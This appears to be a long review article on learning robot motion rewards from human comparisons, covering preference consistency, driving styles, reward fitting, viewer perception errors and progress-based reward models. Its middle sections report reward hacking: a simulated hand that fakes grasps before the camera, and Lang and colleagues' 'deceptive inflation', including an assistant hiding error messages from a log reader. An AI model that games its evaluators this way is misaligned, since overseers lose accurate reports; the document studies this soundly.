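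This doesn't mean that people agree with one another. About 39% chose the straight approach, and demographics explain almost none of the difference between them and the rest. Hostettler showed each pair only once and didn't let people say they had no preference, so the split could come from disagreement, noise or guessing. The even split on speed could mean that nobody cared, or that half strongly wanted a fast arm and half a slow one. The participants also watched an arm that had no task, and about 40% of them had no experience with robots.

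Findings about gender also vary between experiments. According to Hostettler's review, *A personalized robot companion?* by Syrdal, Koay and colleagues found that men let a mobile robot come closer from the side and women let it come closer from the front. In the online experiment, both men and women preferred the side. But Syrdal and colleagues tested only 33 people, and they measured where people stopped the robot, while the online experiment measured which video people preferred.

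Few studies have asked the same people for the same judgement twice, which would help show whether judgements last. Woods and colleagues asked people twice which direction they preferred a robot to approach from, but once live and once on video, so the change of format may have affected some answers. Hirose et al.'s data are more suitable because each viewer judged every pair of finger movements twice.

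How consistent people are depends on how different the motions are, so no single figure describes it. Under Tucker and colleagues' formula, someone who prefers one motion to another by exactly the amount of noise in one impression will repeat their answer about 64% of the time. If the difference is twice as large, they will repeat it about 86% of the time. Someone who seems unreliable when comparing two similar motions may therefore be very consistent when the motions are clearly different.

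### Can people learn what to expect?

People also differ in how they expect a robot to move, as they did for the two-armed robot HERB. Dragan therefore argues in *Legible Robot Motion Planning* that, to be predictable, a robot has to adapt to whoever is watching it. People might instead adapt to the robot, and Dragan and Srinivasa tested how far they can in *Familiarization to Robot Motion*.

Twenty-five people online were told to learn how the robot HERB moved by watching videos of it reaching for a bottle in 13 places on a table. They took a test before and after watching. For each question, they looked at a picture of HERB about to reach, described how they thought the arm would move, and then picked which of three videos matched their description. The three motions differed by at least 20 cm at the hand or the elbow, so confusing them could matter to someone standing beside the robot.

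People picked the right video 62% of the time before the training and 77% after it. For another 24 people, the researchers made the motion less natural by having HERB move its shoulder more and its wrist less, which is the opposite of how people reach. This group improved from 34%, about the same as guessing among three videos, to only 48%. When the natural motion was one of the options, more people still picked it (48%) than the motion they had just studied (43%).

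Seeing more examples of the unnatural motion didn't help. People who saw 21 did no better than those who saw 13, and those who saw 29 did slightly worse, though this may be chance. Even with the natural motion, people did not improve on bottle positions at the edge of the table, which the training had left out. They were confident that they could predict the arm (5.76 out of 7), but they still got about a quarter of the answers wrong.

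An engineer therefore can't assume that people will get used to any motion, however odd, as long as it is consistent. But the whole session averaged less than an hour, and people may learn more from living with a robot for months.

The researchers also asked 16 people to stand as close to the real HERB as they could while still feeling sure that its arm wouldn't hit them. After watching the training videos, they stood about 19 cm closer, and half of them were now too close to be safe. Their comfort ratings barely changed, since they had started at 6.5 out of 7. Nobody did the test twice without training in between, so people may have moved closer partly because it was their second try. If the training was responsible, it made some of them overconfident.

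### Living with a robot for weeks

In *Living with Robots* (Koay, Syrdal and colleagues, 2007), 12 people each spent eight sessions of about an hour with a robot in a house over five weeks. In weeks 1, 2 and 5, they pressed a button when the robot had come as close as they wanted. The average distance was 57 cm in the first two weeks and 51 cm in the fifth. With so few people, this change was not statistically significant (p = 0.066).

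Some preferences from the first meeting seemed to fade. In week 1, the 33 participants let the robot come closer from the front and to one side (55 cm) than from straight ahead (58 cm), and let mechanical-looking robots come closer than humanlike ones. Among the 12 who stayed, neither difference was significant in the later weeks, and by week 5 they let the robot come slightly closer from straight ahead. The evidence about appearance is especially weak, because the 12 were split among four robot designs, with only three people meeting each.

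The effect of the task was more stable. Averaged over the three measurements, people stopped the robot at 50 cm when they had to examine cups on its tray, and at 57 to 58 cm when they gave it voice commands or it drove past. A robot that learned only from first meetings might keep avoiding head-on approaches after people had stopped minding them, but it would probably still be right to come closer when handing something over.

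In *Long-term evaluation of a social robot in real homes*, de Graaf, Ben Allouch and van Dijk (2016) placed 70 robots in homes for up to six months and questioned people at six points. People's opinions of the robot as a whole fell at first and later recovered. Opinions of its motion may not follow the same pattern, but the study shows that results can depend on when researchers ask. Experience doesn't always make people more favourable. In Hashimoto and colleagues' study, people who had met the robot Spot before rated it as slightly less safe than the others did.

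### Do people want a car to drive as they do?

Research on self-driving cars suggests that engineers can go wrong if they avoid comparisons, either by copying what people do or by asking them what they want.

Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, had 15 students drive in a simulator with a projection screen, a steering wheel and pedals. In a later session, the students rode as passengers through parts of the same route while the car drove in four styles: defensive, aggressive, another student's and their own. They didn't know that one style was their own, and the researchers had changed the scenery and smoothed the steering to make it harder to recognise. After each of four driving tasks, the students rated how much they would like each style for everyday use and how similar it was to their own driving.

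On average, participants preferred a more defensive driving style than their own, such as one that left more room to the car in front. Depending on the task, 80% to 93% of them preferred the style they thought was closest to their own, but 46% to 67% were wrong about which one that was. One student didn't recognise their own drive and complained that it "gave a lot of room, more than I would have probably".

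This doesn't hold for every person or situation. Six of the 15 students preferred their own style on all four tasks. The difference was significant on only two of the tasks, and on another the average choice was more aggressive than the students' own driving. The students also rated preference and similarity in the same interview, so they may have assumed that the drive they liked was theirs. Similarly, the people making tea with HERB seem to have decided that they had expected the helpful motion. The driving simulator didn't move, so the students judged braking without feeling it.

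Later simulator experiments had similar results. *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (2024) reports that people misclassified their own driving style and generally rated a replay of their driving lower than a more passive style, although some preferred a car that drove as they did. In Shah, Weber and Luedtke's *Empirical Validation of Human-Centered Driving Style Parameterization in Highly Automated Vehicles*, 14 people adjusted the car's style themselves and chose lower speeds, smoother acceleration and larger gaps than in their own driving.

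A test in real cars gave more mixed results. Vasile, Seitz and colleagues (2023), in *Influences of Personal Driving Styles and Experienced System Characteristics*, studied 42 Mercedes-Benz employees on a German motorway. The employees drove as usual on the way out, and the researchers asked them to drive back as they would want an automated car to. They then rode the same route as passengers in a car that drove defensively, while a safety driver supervised its assistance systems and sometimes took over.

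The 23 people who normally drove about as defensively as the car rated its comfort higher than the 19 who drove more aggressively did (2.26 against 1.83, on a scale from −3 to 3). This doesn't show that people want a car to copy them, because nobody rode in a copy of their own driving. The more aggressive drivers may have found this car too slow, or they may be more critical passengers in general. The analysis also treated each person's ratings of many situations as independent, which makes the difference look more certain than it is.

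The employees described their own driving fairly accurately, and thought a passenger would call it sportier than they did (2.90 against 2.62 out of 5). Vasile and colleagues suggest that people know the same ride feels livelier to someone who isn't driving. If so, a car that copied its owner exactly would feel faster than the owner thinks they drive, and a gentler car would feel familiar. This could explain why Basu and colleagues' students mistook other styles for their own. The same could happen with a robotic wheelchair that learned from its user's steering.

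When asked which style they would want in an automated car, 26 of the 42 employees chose the defensive one they had just experienced, either as their only choice or along with other styles. 23 people drove that way themselves, so at least three of the faster drivers would accept a car that drove more defensively than they did. This preference barely showed in their demonstrations on the way back, because on average people drove almost exactly as they had on the way out.

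## What does a robot learn from comparisons when viewers miss something?

Comparisons let people ask for a car that drives more carefully than they would, because they choose between motions instead of demonstrating one. But the usual method for turning their choices into a reward function assumes that they perceived everything relevant about the motions they compared.

### From choices to a reward function

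An engineer first chooses motion features and describes each trajectory by its values for them. For the robot with the glass of water, suppose she uses how many seconds the delivery takes and the robot's closeness to the woman in the armchair. Closeness is 0 if the robot stays at least 80 cm from the woman, and it rises by 1 for every 40 cm the robot comes inside that distance.

The reward function is then the weighted sum

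$$R = -\,w_{\text{time}}\times\text{duration}\;-\;w_{\text{close}}\times\text{closeness}$$

The minus signs are there because people dislike both waiting and having the robot close, so a larger weight means a stronger dislike. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024) uses the same kind of weighted sum and describes the goal of preference learning as finding the weights.

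The engineer also needs a model of how people choose. If trajectory A has reward *R<sub>A</sub>* and trajectory B has reward *R<sub>B</sub>*, the standard formula for the probability that someone chooses A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(R_A-R_B)}}$$

When the rewards are equal, people choose A half the time. If A is better by one point, they choose it 73% of the time, and if by three points, 95%. Chess ratings work similarly, as Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) point out in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. The difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other.

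To fit the weights, a program starts with a guess and calculates how probable the formula makes each answer that people actually gave. It then adjusts the weights to make those answers more probable, which means minimising

$$L = -\sum_i \log P_i$$

where *P<sub>i</sub>* is the calculated probability of the *i*-th answer. An answer that the formula already considered 95% likely barely changes the weights, while one that it considered 5% likely changes them a lot. The features on which the two trajectories differ most change most.

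Finally, the robot looks for the trajectory with the highest reward. It can score a list of candidates and pick the best, or use reinforcement learning, in which it tries many motions and gradually does more of whatever scores well.

This works if people's choices follow the formula. Each choice probability corresponds to exactly one difference in reward, so with enough answers a program can work out how much better any trajectory is than any other. It can't determine whether all its reward estimates are off by the same amount, but that wouldn't change which trajectory is best. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) trace this result to earlier work by Skalse and colleagues and stress that it requires people to see everything that affects the reward.

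### Where the method came from

Jain, Wojcik and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Trajectory Preferences for Manipulators via Iterative Improvement*, already scored trajectories with a weighted sum of features, including how close the carried object came to other things, how far it tilted and how much it oscillated. They taught a Baxter robot to move groceries at a checkout. A user either went through a ranked list of planned motions on a screen and clicked on the first one that was better than the robot's top choice, or corrected part of the path by moving the arm by hand. After each correction, the program shifted the weights towards the features of the better trajectory.

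In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2017), Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues had people compare two trajectories at a time in a driving scenario. Their program chose each comparison to rule out as many of the remaining possible reward weights as it could, so it needed fewer comparisons to find good weights.

Christiano and colleagues replaced the engineer's list of features with a neural network that scored each moment of a clip. Contractors compared clips lasting one to two seconds and usually needed three to five seconds per answer. The researchers used 700 answers per task to train simulated robots on eight tasks, with varying success. Contractors could also call two clips equally good, which counted as half a vote for each. If they said they couldn't compare the clips, the researchers left the pair out.

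Suppose two clips differ only in how close the robot comes to a person, and a viewer misses the difference. If the viewer answers "equally good", the program takes this as evidence that closeness doesn't matter. If the viewer answers that they can't compare the clips, the program learns nothing, which is safer.

### Viewers who register a quarter of the closeness

Suppose everyone who sits in the armchair has the same preferences. Each second of waiting lowers a trajectory's reward by one point, and each unit of closeness lowers it by two. Trajectory A takes 4 seconds and passes 40 cm from the person, so its closeness is 1 and its reward is −4 − 2 = −6. Trajectory B takes 5 seconds and stays 80 cm away, so its closeness is 0 and its reward is −5. B is better by one point, and people in the armchair choose A only 27% of the time.

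This comparison shows only that the penalty for a unit of closeness is one point larger than the penalty for a second of waiting, which isn't enough to determine both weights. The engineer therefore also asks people to compare two deliveries that both stay 80 cm away, one lasting 4 seconds and the other 5. They choose the shorter one 73% of the time, so the penalty for a second of waiting is one point, and the penalty for a unit of closeness must be two.

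Now suppose she shows recordings to other people with the same preferences. Because a recording hides some of what makes a close robot unsettling, they register only a quarter of the closeness. To them, A seems to be worth −4 − 0.5 = −4.5, which is half a point better than B, and they choose it 62% of the time. The program takes its features from the robot's log, where the closeness of A is still 1. It looks for a closeness weight that makes A half a point better than B:

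$$1 - w_{\text{close}} = 0.5 \quad\Rightarrow\quad w_{\text{close}} = 0.5$$

| | People in the armchair | People watching a recording |
|---|---|---|
| Choose A (4 s, 40 cm) over B (5 s, 80 cm) | 27% | 62% |
| Choose 4 s over 5 s when both stay 80 cm away | 73% | 73% |
| Fitted weight for duration | 1 | 1 |
| Fitted weight for closeness | 2 | 0.5 |

The figure of a quarter is invented. Without a comparison of passing distances seen live and on video, nobody knows the real share or whether it is the same for everyone.

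More votes would only make the wrong weight look more certain. When the weight for duration is already known and 100 viewers compare A and B, the 95% confidence interval for the closeness weight runs from about 0.10 to 0.90. With 10,000 viewers, it runs from 0.46 to 0.54. The correct value of 2 is outside both intervals.

Engineers often check a fitted model by testing whether it predicts answers they set aside, but this wouldn't reveal the mistake either. The model would correctly predict that 62% of new viewers choose A. It would also correctly predict their choices between other pairs, as long as they always registered a quarter of the closeness. The mistake would show up only if someone tested the model on people in the armchair.

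#### What the robot does with the wrong weight

With the fitted weights, A scores −4.5 and B scores −5. Viewers chose A 62% of the time, but a robot that maximises its reward chooses it every time. People in the armchair would prefer B in about three deliveries out of four.

A real robot can also choose a path between A and B. Suppose that a delivery with closeness *c* takes 4 + (1 − *c*)² seconds, so that each extra bit of distance costs more time than the one before. The reward is then highest when

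$$c = 1 - \frac{w_{\text{close}}}{2}$$

With the correct weight of 2, the robot stays 80 cm away and takes 5 seconds. With the fitted weight of 0.5, its closeness is 0.75, which means it passes at 50 cm and saves about 0.94 seconds. In the hallway experiment by Jafari and colleagues, comfort changed most steeply around half a metre, so this difference could matter to people.

The error grows when the robot finds a path that nobody has compared. Suppose moving a table opens a shortcut that takes 3 seconds but passes 10 cm from the woman, a closeness of 1.75. The shortcut's fitted reward is about −3.9, the best of all the paths, but her actual reward for it is −6.5, the worst of them, and she would choose it over B only 18% of the time. Although the viewers' votes on A and B were fairly balanced, the resulting weight can lead the robot to choose a pass much closer than any they saw.

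### Random errors, systematic errors and missing features

Some mistakes by viewers do less damage than this. Suppose people in the armchair answer at random half the time because they are bored. Their choices move towards 50%, so 38% of them choose A over B and 62% choose the shorter of the two distant deliveries. The program fits a weight of 0.47 for duration and 0.94 for closeness. Both weights are too small, but the robot still penalizes a unit of closeness twice as much as a second, so it picks the same path.

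Random errors mainly increase the number of answers needed. Showing that most people prefer B would take about five times as many answers as it would if nobody guessed. Christiano and colleagues allowed for such errors by assuming that people respond at random 10% of the time. Without this correction, a few careless answers about an obvious difference can make the program estimate that the difference is small.

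Averaging doesn't remove an error that everyone makes in the same direction. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for preference learning, notes that the standard formula describes people who make random mistakes. Like the usual methods, it doesn't assume that the program knows how people are systematically biased, and it warns that estimates made without that knowledge can be poor.

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, write this kind of bias into the formula. They give each feature its own attention factor β, which multiplies the weight:

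$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\sum_l \beta_l\, w_l\,(\phi_l(A)-\phi_l(B))}}$$

Here φ<sub>*l*</sub> is the value of feature *l* and *w<sub>l</sub>* is its weight. A β of 0 means that people choose as if the feature didn't exist. Merker and colleagues had limited attention in mind. In their example, a user teaches a robot to carry a mug of coffee and pays little attention to how close it comes to a person. The formula also describes viewers who pay attention but can't see the closeness properly. In the armchair example, the viewers' β for closeness is 1/4.

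In the formula, the votes depend only on β multiplied by *w*, so they can't reveal the problem. Viewers who notice a quarter of the closeness and dislike it with a weight of 2 give the same answers as viewers who notice all of it and dislike it with a weight of 0.5. To tell the two groups apart, an engineer needs other evidence, such as ratings from people in the room.

Viewers can also give a feature too much weight, as they might with the head turn that some people at the door missed. The robot would then learn to exaggerate something that people near it barely notice. That would waste time, but it is less worrying than learning to pass too close.

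A different problem arises when people perceive a feature that the engineer has left out of the reward function. Suppose people in the armchair also dislike hard braking and take off one point for it, and every 4-second delivery brakes hard while every 5-second delivery brakes gently. When both deliveries stay 80 cm away, the shorter one saves a second but loses a point for its braking, so people split 50 to 50. A program whose reward function includes only duration and closeness will infer that people don't mind waiting. The robot then gains no reward by hurrying, even if the engineer later fits a better motor that lets it arrive quickly and stop gently.

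These people made no mistakes, so better recordings or more careful viewers wouldn't help. The engineer would have to add braking to the reward function. She might also have included a feature in the wrong form, such as a fixed weight on distance when people's comfort levels off as the robot gets further away.

Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021) agree in *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* that engineers find it hard to list the right features by hand. They had a neural network learn an extra feature from people's comparisons in a driving scenario, and the resulting reward function predicted the comparisons better than one with only hand-picked features. This method can recover a feature that the engineer forgot if it influenced people's choices, but not one that viewers never noticed, because it didn't affect what they chose.

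### The hand that only seemed to grasp

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes the best-known case of viewers being fooled. A simulated robot that was supposed to learn to grasp objects instead learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping. The evaluators saw a flat picture from one angle and couldn't tell how far the hand was from the object. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the picture to make depth easier to judge.

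The evaluators wanted a grasp and rewarded what looked like one, so the failure did not come from an engineer's mistake with the features. Reinforcement learning worked as intended and found a motion that earned their approval. The robot probably learned to hold its hand in front of the object because that is easier than picking the object up.

Christiano and colleagues, who describe the same method, found that asking people for new comparisons while the robot was learning stopped it from exploiting mistakes in the fitted reward function, since people could see the strange new motions and vote against them. But more comparisons can't correct a mistake that people keep making. The evaluators would have approved of the hand in front of the object each time they saw it.

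Viewers in the armchair example underestimated the closeness of every trajectory by the same proportion, but with the hand they may have been wrong only about a few special positions. Reinforcement learning could still lead the robot to those positions, even if a test on ordinary motions showed that viewers were nearly always right.

### Rewarding what the viewer believes

Lang and colleagues model this problem with a person who sees only an observation, such as a video, and forms a belief that assigns a probability to each thing that might have happened. The person works out how good each trajectory is on average under this belief, then chooses between two trajectories according to the standard formula. If the program assumes that the person saw everything, it learns how good each trajectory looks rather than how good it is.

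Suppose that, in a made-up version of the grasping task, the robot earns 10 points for a successful grasp and loses one point for each second it takes. It can grasp the ball in 5 seconds with its hand blocking the view, or hold its hand in front of the ball in 2 seconds without touching it. These two motions look the same at the end. It can also grasp the ball and then turn it towards the camera, which takes 7 seconds and lets the viewer see that the grasp succeeded. The table shows each motion's actual score and the score that two different viewers would expect it to get. The trusting viewer thinks a hidden ball is 80% likely to be in the hand, and the sceptical viewer thinks it is 30% likely.

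| What the robot does | Real value | To a trusting viewer | To a sceptical viewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasps the ball out of view | 5 | 3 | −2 |
| Holds its hand in front of the ball | −2 | 6 | 1 |
| Grasps the ball and shows it | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The best motion is to grasp the ball out of view, but the robot wouldn't learn that from either viewer's votes. If the viewer is trusting, the robot learns to fake the grasp. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, meaning that the robot scores higher by making people overestimate it more, whether or not it intends to deceive them.

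The robot learns from the sceptical viewer to spend two extra seconds showing the ball. This gives the viewer an accurate picture of what happened but loses two points of real value, which Lang and colleagues call overjustification. A delivery robot that learned from sceptical viewers might similarly make a wide, slow detour that looks safe on camera but annoys the person waiting for the water.

Lang and colleagues prove that these are the only two ways for this kind of learning to go wrong, provided that what happens completely determines what the viewer sees. If the motion that looks best isn't the best, and the best one looks worse, the robot must be doing at least one of the two. The proof assumes that the program has unlimited votes and finds the best-looking motion exactly. It also assumes that viewers otherwise choose as the standard formula says, which the researchers consider optimistic.

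#### Can a program correct for what viewers miss?

A program with an accurate model of what viewers believe could interpret their votes correctly. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) explains this with the simulated hand. If the model includes the viewers' belief that the ball was in the hand, the program can treat their approval as a vote for grasping and reward grasping from then on.

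The correction would also work in the armchair example. If the engineer knew that viewers register a quarter of the closeness, she could give the program a closeness of 0.25 for A instead of 1. The equation would become 1 − 0.25*w* = 0.5, which would give the correct weight of 2. But she would have to know the share, because if she thought it was a half, she would get a weight of 1.

Even with unlimited votes, knowing what viewers believe isn't always enough to work out what they value. If they don't notice the closeness at all, its weight *w* is multiplied by 0 in the equation, so every weight fits equally well. Lang and colleagues call what remains undetermined the ambiguity. In the grasping task, the trusting viewer thinks a hidden ball is in the hand 80% of the time, so the votes determine only that a weighted average of the two outcomes is worth 8 points. That average fits a grasp worth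 10 points and a miss worth 0, but it also fits a grasp worth 7.5 and a miss worth 10, and a robot that adopted the second pair of values would miss on purpose.

Other comparisons can remove this ambiguity. If viewers also judge motions in which the robot shows the ball, and a grasp is worth the same whether or not they can see it, the robot can infer from their votes that a grasp is worth 10 points and a miss is worth nothing. Lang and Forré work out when the true values can be recovered in general. They describe each trajectory by its features and consider what viewers believe those features to be. The votes determine the true values if the combinations of features that viewers believe occurred are varied enough to cover those that can really occur.

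Lang and colleagues tested the correction in two small simulated tasks, with two settings each. An AI assistant installed software while a simulated person read a log of what it had done, and the assistant could hide error messages or fill the log with unnecessary detail. The standard method never found the best behaviour. A version that was given the simulated person's exact beliefs found it in three of the four settings, but the researchers attributed one of these successes to luck because, according to their theory, the votes were not enough to determine the best behaviour.

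Nobody knows people's beliefs this exactly, and it is unclear how much small errors in the assumed beliefs matter. Lang and colleagues prove that such errors lead to only small errors in the reward function if there is no ambiguity. For robots that learn from demonstrations, however, *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) shows that, in theory, an arbitrarily small error in the assumed model of a person can produce a large error in the reward. In its experiments, though, the reward consistently became more accurate as the model of the person improved.

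The armchair example suggests that both can be right. If viewers register 25% of the closeness and the engineer assumes 26%, she gets a weight of 1.92, close to the correct weight of 2. If they register only 2% and she assumes 1%, she gets 4. So corrections work best for features that viewers see fairly well and are least reliable for features they mostly miss, even though those need the most correction.

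### What current reward models compare

In all of these cases, people look at the motions and choose, but researchers who build large reward models for robots now often produce comparisons without asking anyone. Such a model takes a video of a robot and a written instruction, and scores how well the robot is doing. Engineers can use it to train robots on tasks that were not in the model's training data.

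Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *ROBOMETER*, trained one of these models on more than a million trajectories from 21 kinds of robot and from people. Robometer learns to estimate how far a task has progressed at each moment of a video. It also learns to say which of two videos is better, which lets it use failed attempts that nobody has scored. The training program makes these comparisons in three ways:

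- **Different outcomes:** It takes two attempts at the same task and marks the more successful one as better. For example, a demonstration by an expert beats a failed attempt.
- **Different tasks:** It takes videos of two tasks, picks the instruction for one of them, and marks the video that matches the instruction as better.
- **Rewound video:** It takes a successful video and makes a version in which the robot appears to undo some of its work. The original counts as better.

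People still provide some of the information behind Robometer. Operators recorded the demonstrations, and evaluators scored how much of the task the robot had completed in about 12,000 trajectories from a project called RoboArena. But the researchers didn't ask anyone to make new comparisons. They instruct the model to identify which trajectory "makes more progress towards the task", so the comparison is about progress, not comfort.

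This avoids some of the problems with viewers. A recorded success is still a success if the camera was badly placed, as long as whoever recorded it knew what had happened. But it leaves comfort out almost entirely. Trajectories A and B both deliver the glass of water, so the program would count both as complete successes and never pair them as different outcomes. Robometer could learn that delivering the water is better than dropping it without learning whether 40 cm is too close.

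Sampling frames from the videos also removes much of the timing. Liang and colleagues reduce each video to eight frames, spaced evenly over the part they use, so that the model can't rate a video higher just because it is longer. If a robot follows the same path at half the speed, the eight frames look almost the same. A long pause would still show, but the difference between gentle and hard braking mostly would not. Training Robometer to evaluate speed or jerk would require changing the input as well as the labels.

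Rewarding progress can still make a robot safer when unsafe motion gets in the way of the task. In one experiment, Robometer's rewards raised a robot arm's success rate from 20% to 85%, and the arm learned to avoid collisions and stopped moving the wrong object. But a close pass that startles someone doesn't stop the robot from finishing, so the labels don't discourage it. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that Robometer can't sense contact forces and hasn't been trained to predict safety-critical states. They suggest adding a separate output trained on safety labels.

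Other recent projects get their labels in similar ways. *Progress-Guided Preference Generation for Aligning Generative Control Policies* (2026) calculates preferences from a robot's progress to avoid asking people at all. *Event2Reward* (2026) uses the recorded outcome to decide which of two trajectories counts as better, and tests only whether the resulting model picks the successful one. A high score shows that the model can recognise success, but not that its ranking of two successful motions would match people's.

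*Position* (Tian, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) compared three other reward models directly with people's judgements. It used videos from RoboArena, whose evaluators score each attempt from 0 to 100 and explain some of their preferences, for example by mentioning an unstable grasp or an unsafe contact. On simple tasks, where the robot picked something up and put it down, the models agreed with the evaluators about which of two attempts was better 72% to 77% of the time. When the robot had to use a tool, they agreed 52% to 62% of the time, and guessing would give 50%.

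Tian and colleagues also recorded a robot that was told to lift a lid with two hands and put it on the table without hitting a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but all three models gave the robot a high score. The scores seem to have depended on the lid's visible progress towards the table and very little on the collision, even though the instruction mentioned it. The collision was easy to see in the video, but a person's discomfort at a robot passing too close may not be visible at all, and an instruction to bring someone a glass of water wouldn't normally mention it.

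## How can comparisons be collected so that they capture what people care about?

Labels based on task progress don't measure comfort, so engineers who want a robot to respect it still need evidence from people. Asking better questions solves some of the problems with comparisons, but other problems require a different kind of evidence, such as a person pushing the robot away by hand.

### Telling people what to look at

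Someone comparing two whole trajectories has to weigh distance, speed and everything else at once, and may overlook the feature the robot most needs to learn about. In Merker and colleagues' method, people first demonstrate the task. A program uses the variation in their demonstrations to work out which features they controlled carefully and which they neglected, while a language model identifies features that are irrelevant to the task. The program keeps its weight estimates for the carefully controlled features, treats the weights of neglected features as unknown, and assumes that the weights of irrelevant features are near zero.

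It then asks people to compare pairs of trajectories, choosing each pair so that the answer narrows down the weights as much as possible. The neglected features have the least certain weights, so the pairs differ mainly in those. Before the comparisons, the robot names the feature it is unsure about and asks people to focus on it.

Twelve people tried this with simulated trajectories of an arm carrying coffee past a laptop and a person. After ten comparisons per task, the learned rewards were more accurate when the program chose its questions this way, and also when people received the explanation. Using both helped more than their separate effects would suggest. Explanations made the questions easier to answer, though people didn't clearly prefer having them. One participant wasn't sure how much to prioritise the named feature over the others.

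The study didn't test whether the program can detect neglected features, because the researchers gave it the correct list. In simulations, where it had to detect them itself, the learned rewards scored 13% better after five questions than those from ordinary active learning. The simulations also showed a drawback of explanations. When the simulated people had neglected only one feature, accuracy peaked after a few explained questions and then fell. They considered only the named feature, so their answers didn't show how to balance it against the others.

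An explanation can correct inattention, but it can't help viewers who perceive only a quarter of the robot's closeness because the recording hides the rest. An explanation may also make people pay too much attention. In the handover experiment by Rasch and colleagues, people noticed far more after being told to look for differences. Similarly, a viewer watching for closeness may give it more weight than someone waiting for a drink would.

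### Separating features that change together

If the robot brakes hard on every fast delivery, we can't tell from people's choices whether they dislike the waiting or the braking. An engineer could solve this by starting the robot closer to the armchair, so that it can arrive quickly and still brake gently.

*CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) automates this kind of change. The program samples several sets of reward weights that fit the answers so far and finds the best trajectory for each set. It then looks for the pair whose comparison would narrow down the weights most. It also searches for changes to the simulated surroundings that would make the comparison more informative, such as rearranging the objects on a table or changing the surface of a path.

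Twenty-five people recruited on a university campus answered six comparisons per task with this method and with two others. The table shows the median correlation between the learned rewards and the correct ones:

| Method | Carrying a cup over a table | Choosing a delivery route |
|---|---|---|
| Designed surroundings | 0.97 | 0.78 |
| Random trajectories in random surroundings | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Fixed surroundings | 0.51 | 0.38 |

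All the advantages of designed surroundings were significant except the one over random surroundings in the table task. People also found it easier to choose between trajectories in designed surroundings.

The researchers could calculate these correlations only because they had told people what to want, such as keeping the cup away from electronics. Merker and colleagues assigned goals too. Such studies show that a method can recover a known rule, which is easier than finding out what people care about. The trajectories also appeared as arrows on a picture, so nobody could judge speed or braking from them.

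People can also change the robot's surroundings instead of its motion. When someone drags a robot arm away from a laptop, the arm also moves away from the edge of the table and takes a longer path, so the correction has several possible explanations. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) suggests replaying the same robot motion while the person moves objects until the motion is acceptable. Since the robot's motion stays the same, its speed or posture can't explain the change.

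In one test, the robot had to avoid a laptop but could ignore the cup next to it. None of the models learned from corrections to the arm that the laptop was the object to avoid. Given edits that moved the laptop away, one model learned roughly the right area to avoid, while two others learned too wide an area. Ngui and colleagues made all the corrections and edits themselves, so nobody yet knows how well other people would do.

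For the water delivery, the woman could slide a virtual armchair back until the robot's path seemed far enough away. This would measure the distance she wants more directly than a series of comparisons, although people often keep virtual robots further away than real ones. The robot couldn't learn anything about braking from this, since it would brake the same way each time.

### Options that people can tell apart

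A comparison is also wasted if people can't see the difference between the motions. Active learning usually looks for motions that differ a lot but are about equally good according to the current weights, because it's hard to predict how people will rank them. The motions people see don't get better as the weights improve, so people may feel that the robot isn't learning. Some search methods instead try variations on the best motion so far. These variations improve, but they can look too similar to rank.

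Dennler, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Improving through Interaction*, combine the two approaches. Their program generates many variations around its current best guess, sorts them into three clusters of similar motions, and shows the motion at the centre of each cluster. The person ranks the three, and the program shifts its guess towards the highest-ranked motions.

Fourteen people used this method to teach a real robot arm to hand them a marker, a cup or a spoon, and to teach a small tabletop robot to gesture. They rated it easier to use than a search without clusters (5.5 against 4.9 on a scale from 0 to 8), and preferred it overall to both that search and ordinary active learning. But in simulations with four or eight motion features, the method found the weights less accurately than active learning, and it was more accurate only with 16 or more.

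The program also measures how different two motions are from a numerical summary of their trajectories, which may not match what people see. Two handovers could be far apart in this summary because the robot brakes much harder in one, yet look the same. It might be better to divide each feature by the smallest difference that people notice. If viewers need a 25% difference in speed to notice it, there is little point in asking them to compare 0.50 m/s with 0.55 m/s. Dennler and colleagues also made every handover last nine seconds, so people couldn't choose a quicker one.

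#### Letting people answer "no difference"

In *Context Matters*, Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025) use answers of "no difference" to learn when a feature matters. They show people two scenes and ask in which the robot better respects a single feature, such as distance from a stove. If the stove is off in both scenes, people can answer that there is no difference, even if the robot is much closer to it in one. A program uses these answers to adjust the feature so that distance counts for less when the stove is off. Ordinary comparisons then determine the feature's weight. The same method could teach a delivery robot that closeness matters more when it is carrying hot tea than cold water.

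Twelve people answered 100 questions about each of two features of a simulated arm carrying a utensil, in sessions of 70 to 90 minutes. They thought the reshaped features matched their preferences better than the original ones, and the improvement levelled off after about 50 questions. Six people had similar views on how the utensil's sharpness should affect the robot's distance from a person, while the other six had five different views.

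"No difference" is fairly easy to interpret here because each question names one feature. An ordinary comparison of clips should also offer "I can't tell", similar to the option Christiano and colleagues gave their contractors. If many people give that answer about a feature, the engineer should test that feature live. But viewers who don't realise they are missing something won't choose "I can't tell".

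### What people do when they can step in

All of these methods require people to stop and answer questions. Someone beside a robot arm can instead push it aside, which shows that something was wrong and what would have been better. Programs that learn from such corrections usually treat every push as a sign that the robot was about to make a mistake, and the absence of a push as approval.

In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, 60 people each supervised a robot arm as it placed 64 shapes in holes of the matching colour. They could guide it by hand at any time. Without their help, the arm would have succeeded 75% of the time for half of the people and 25% of the time for the other half.

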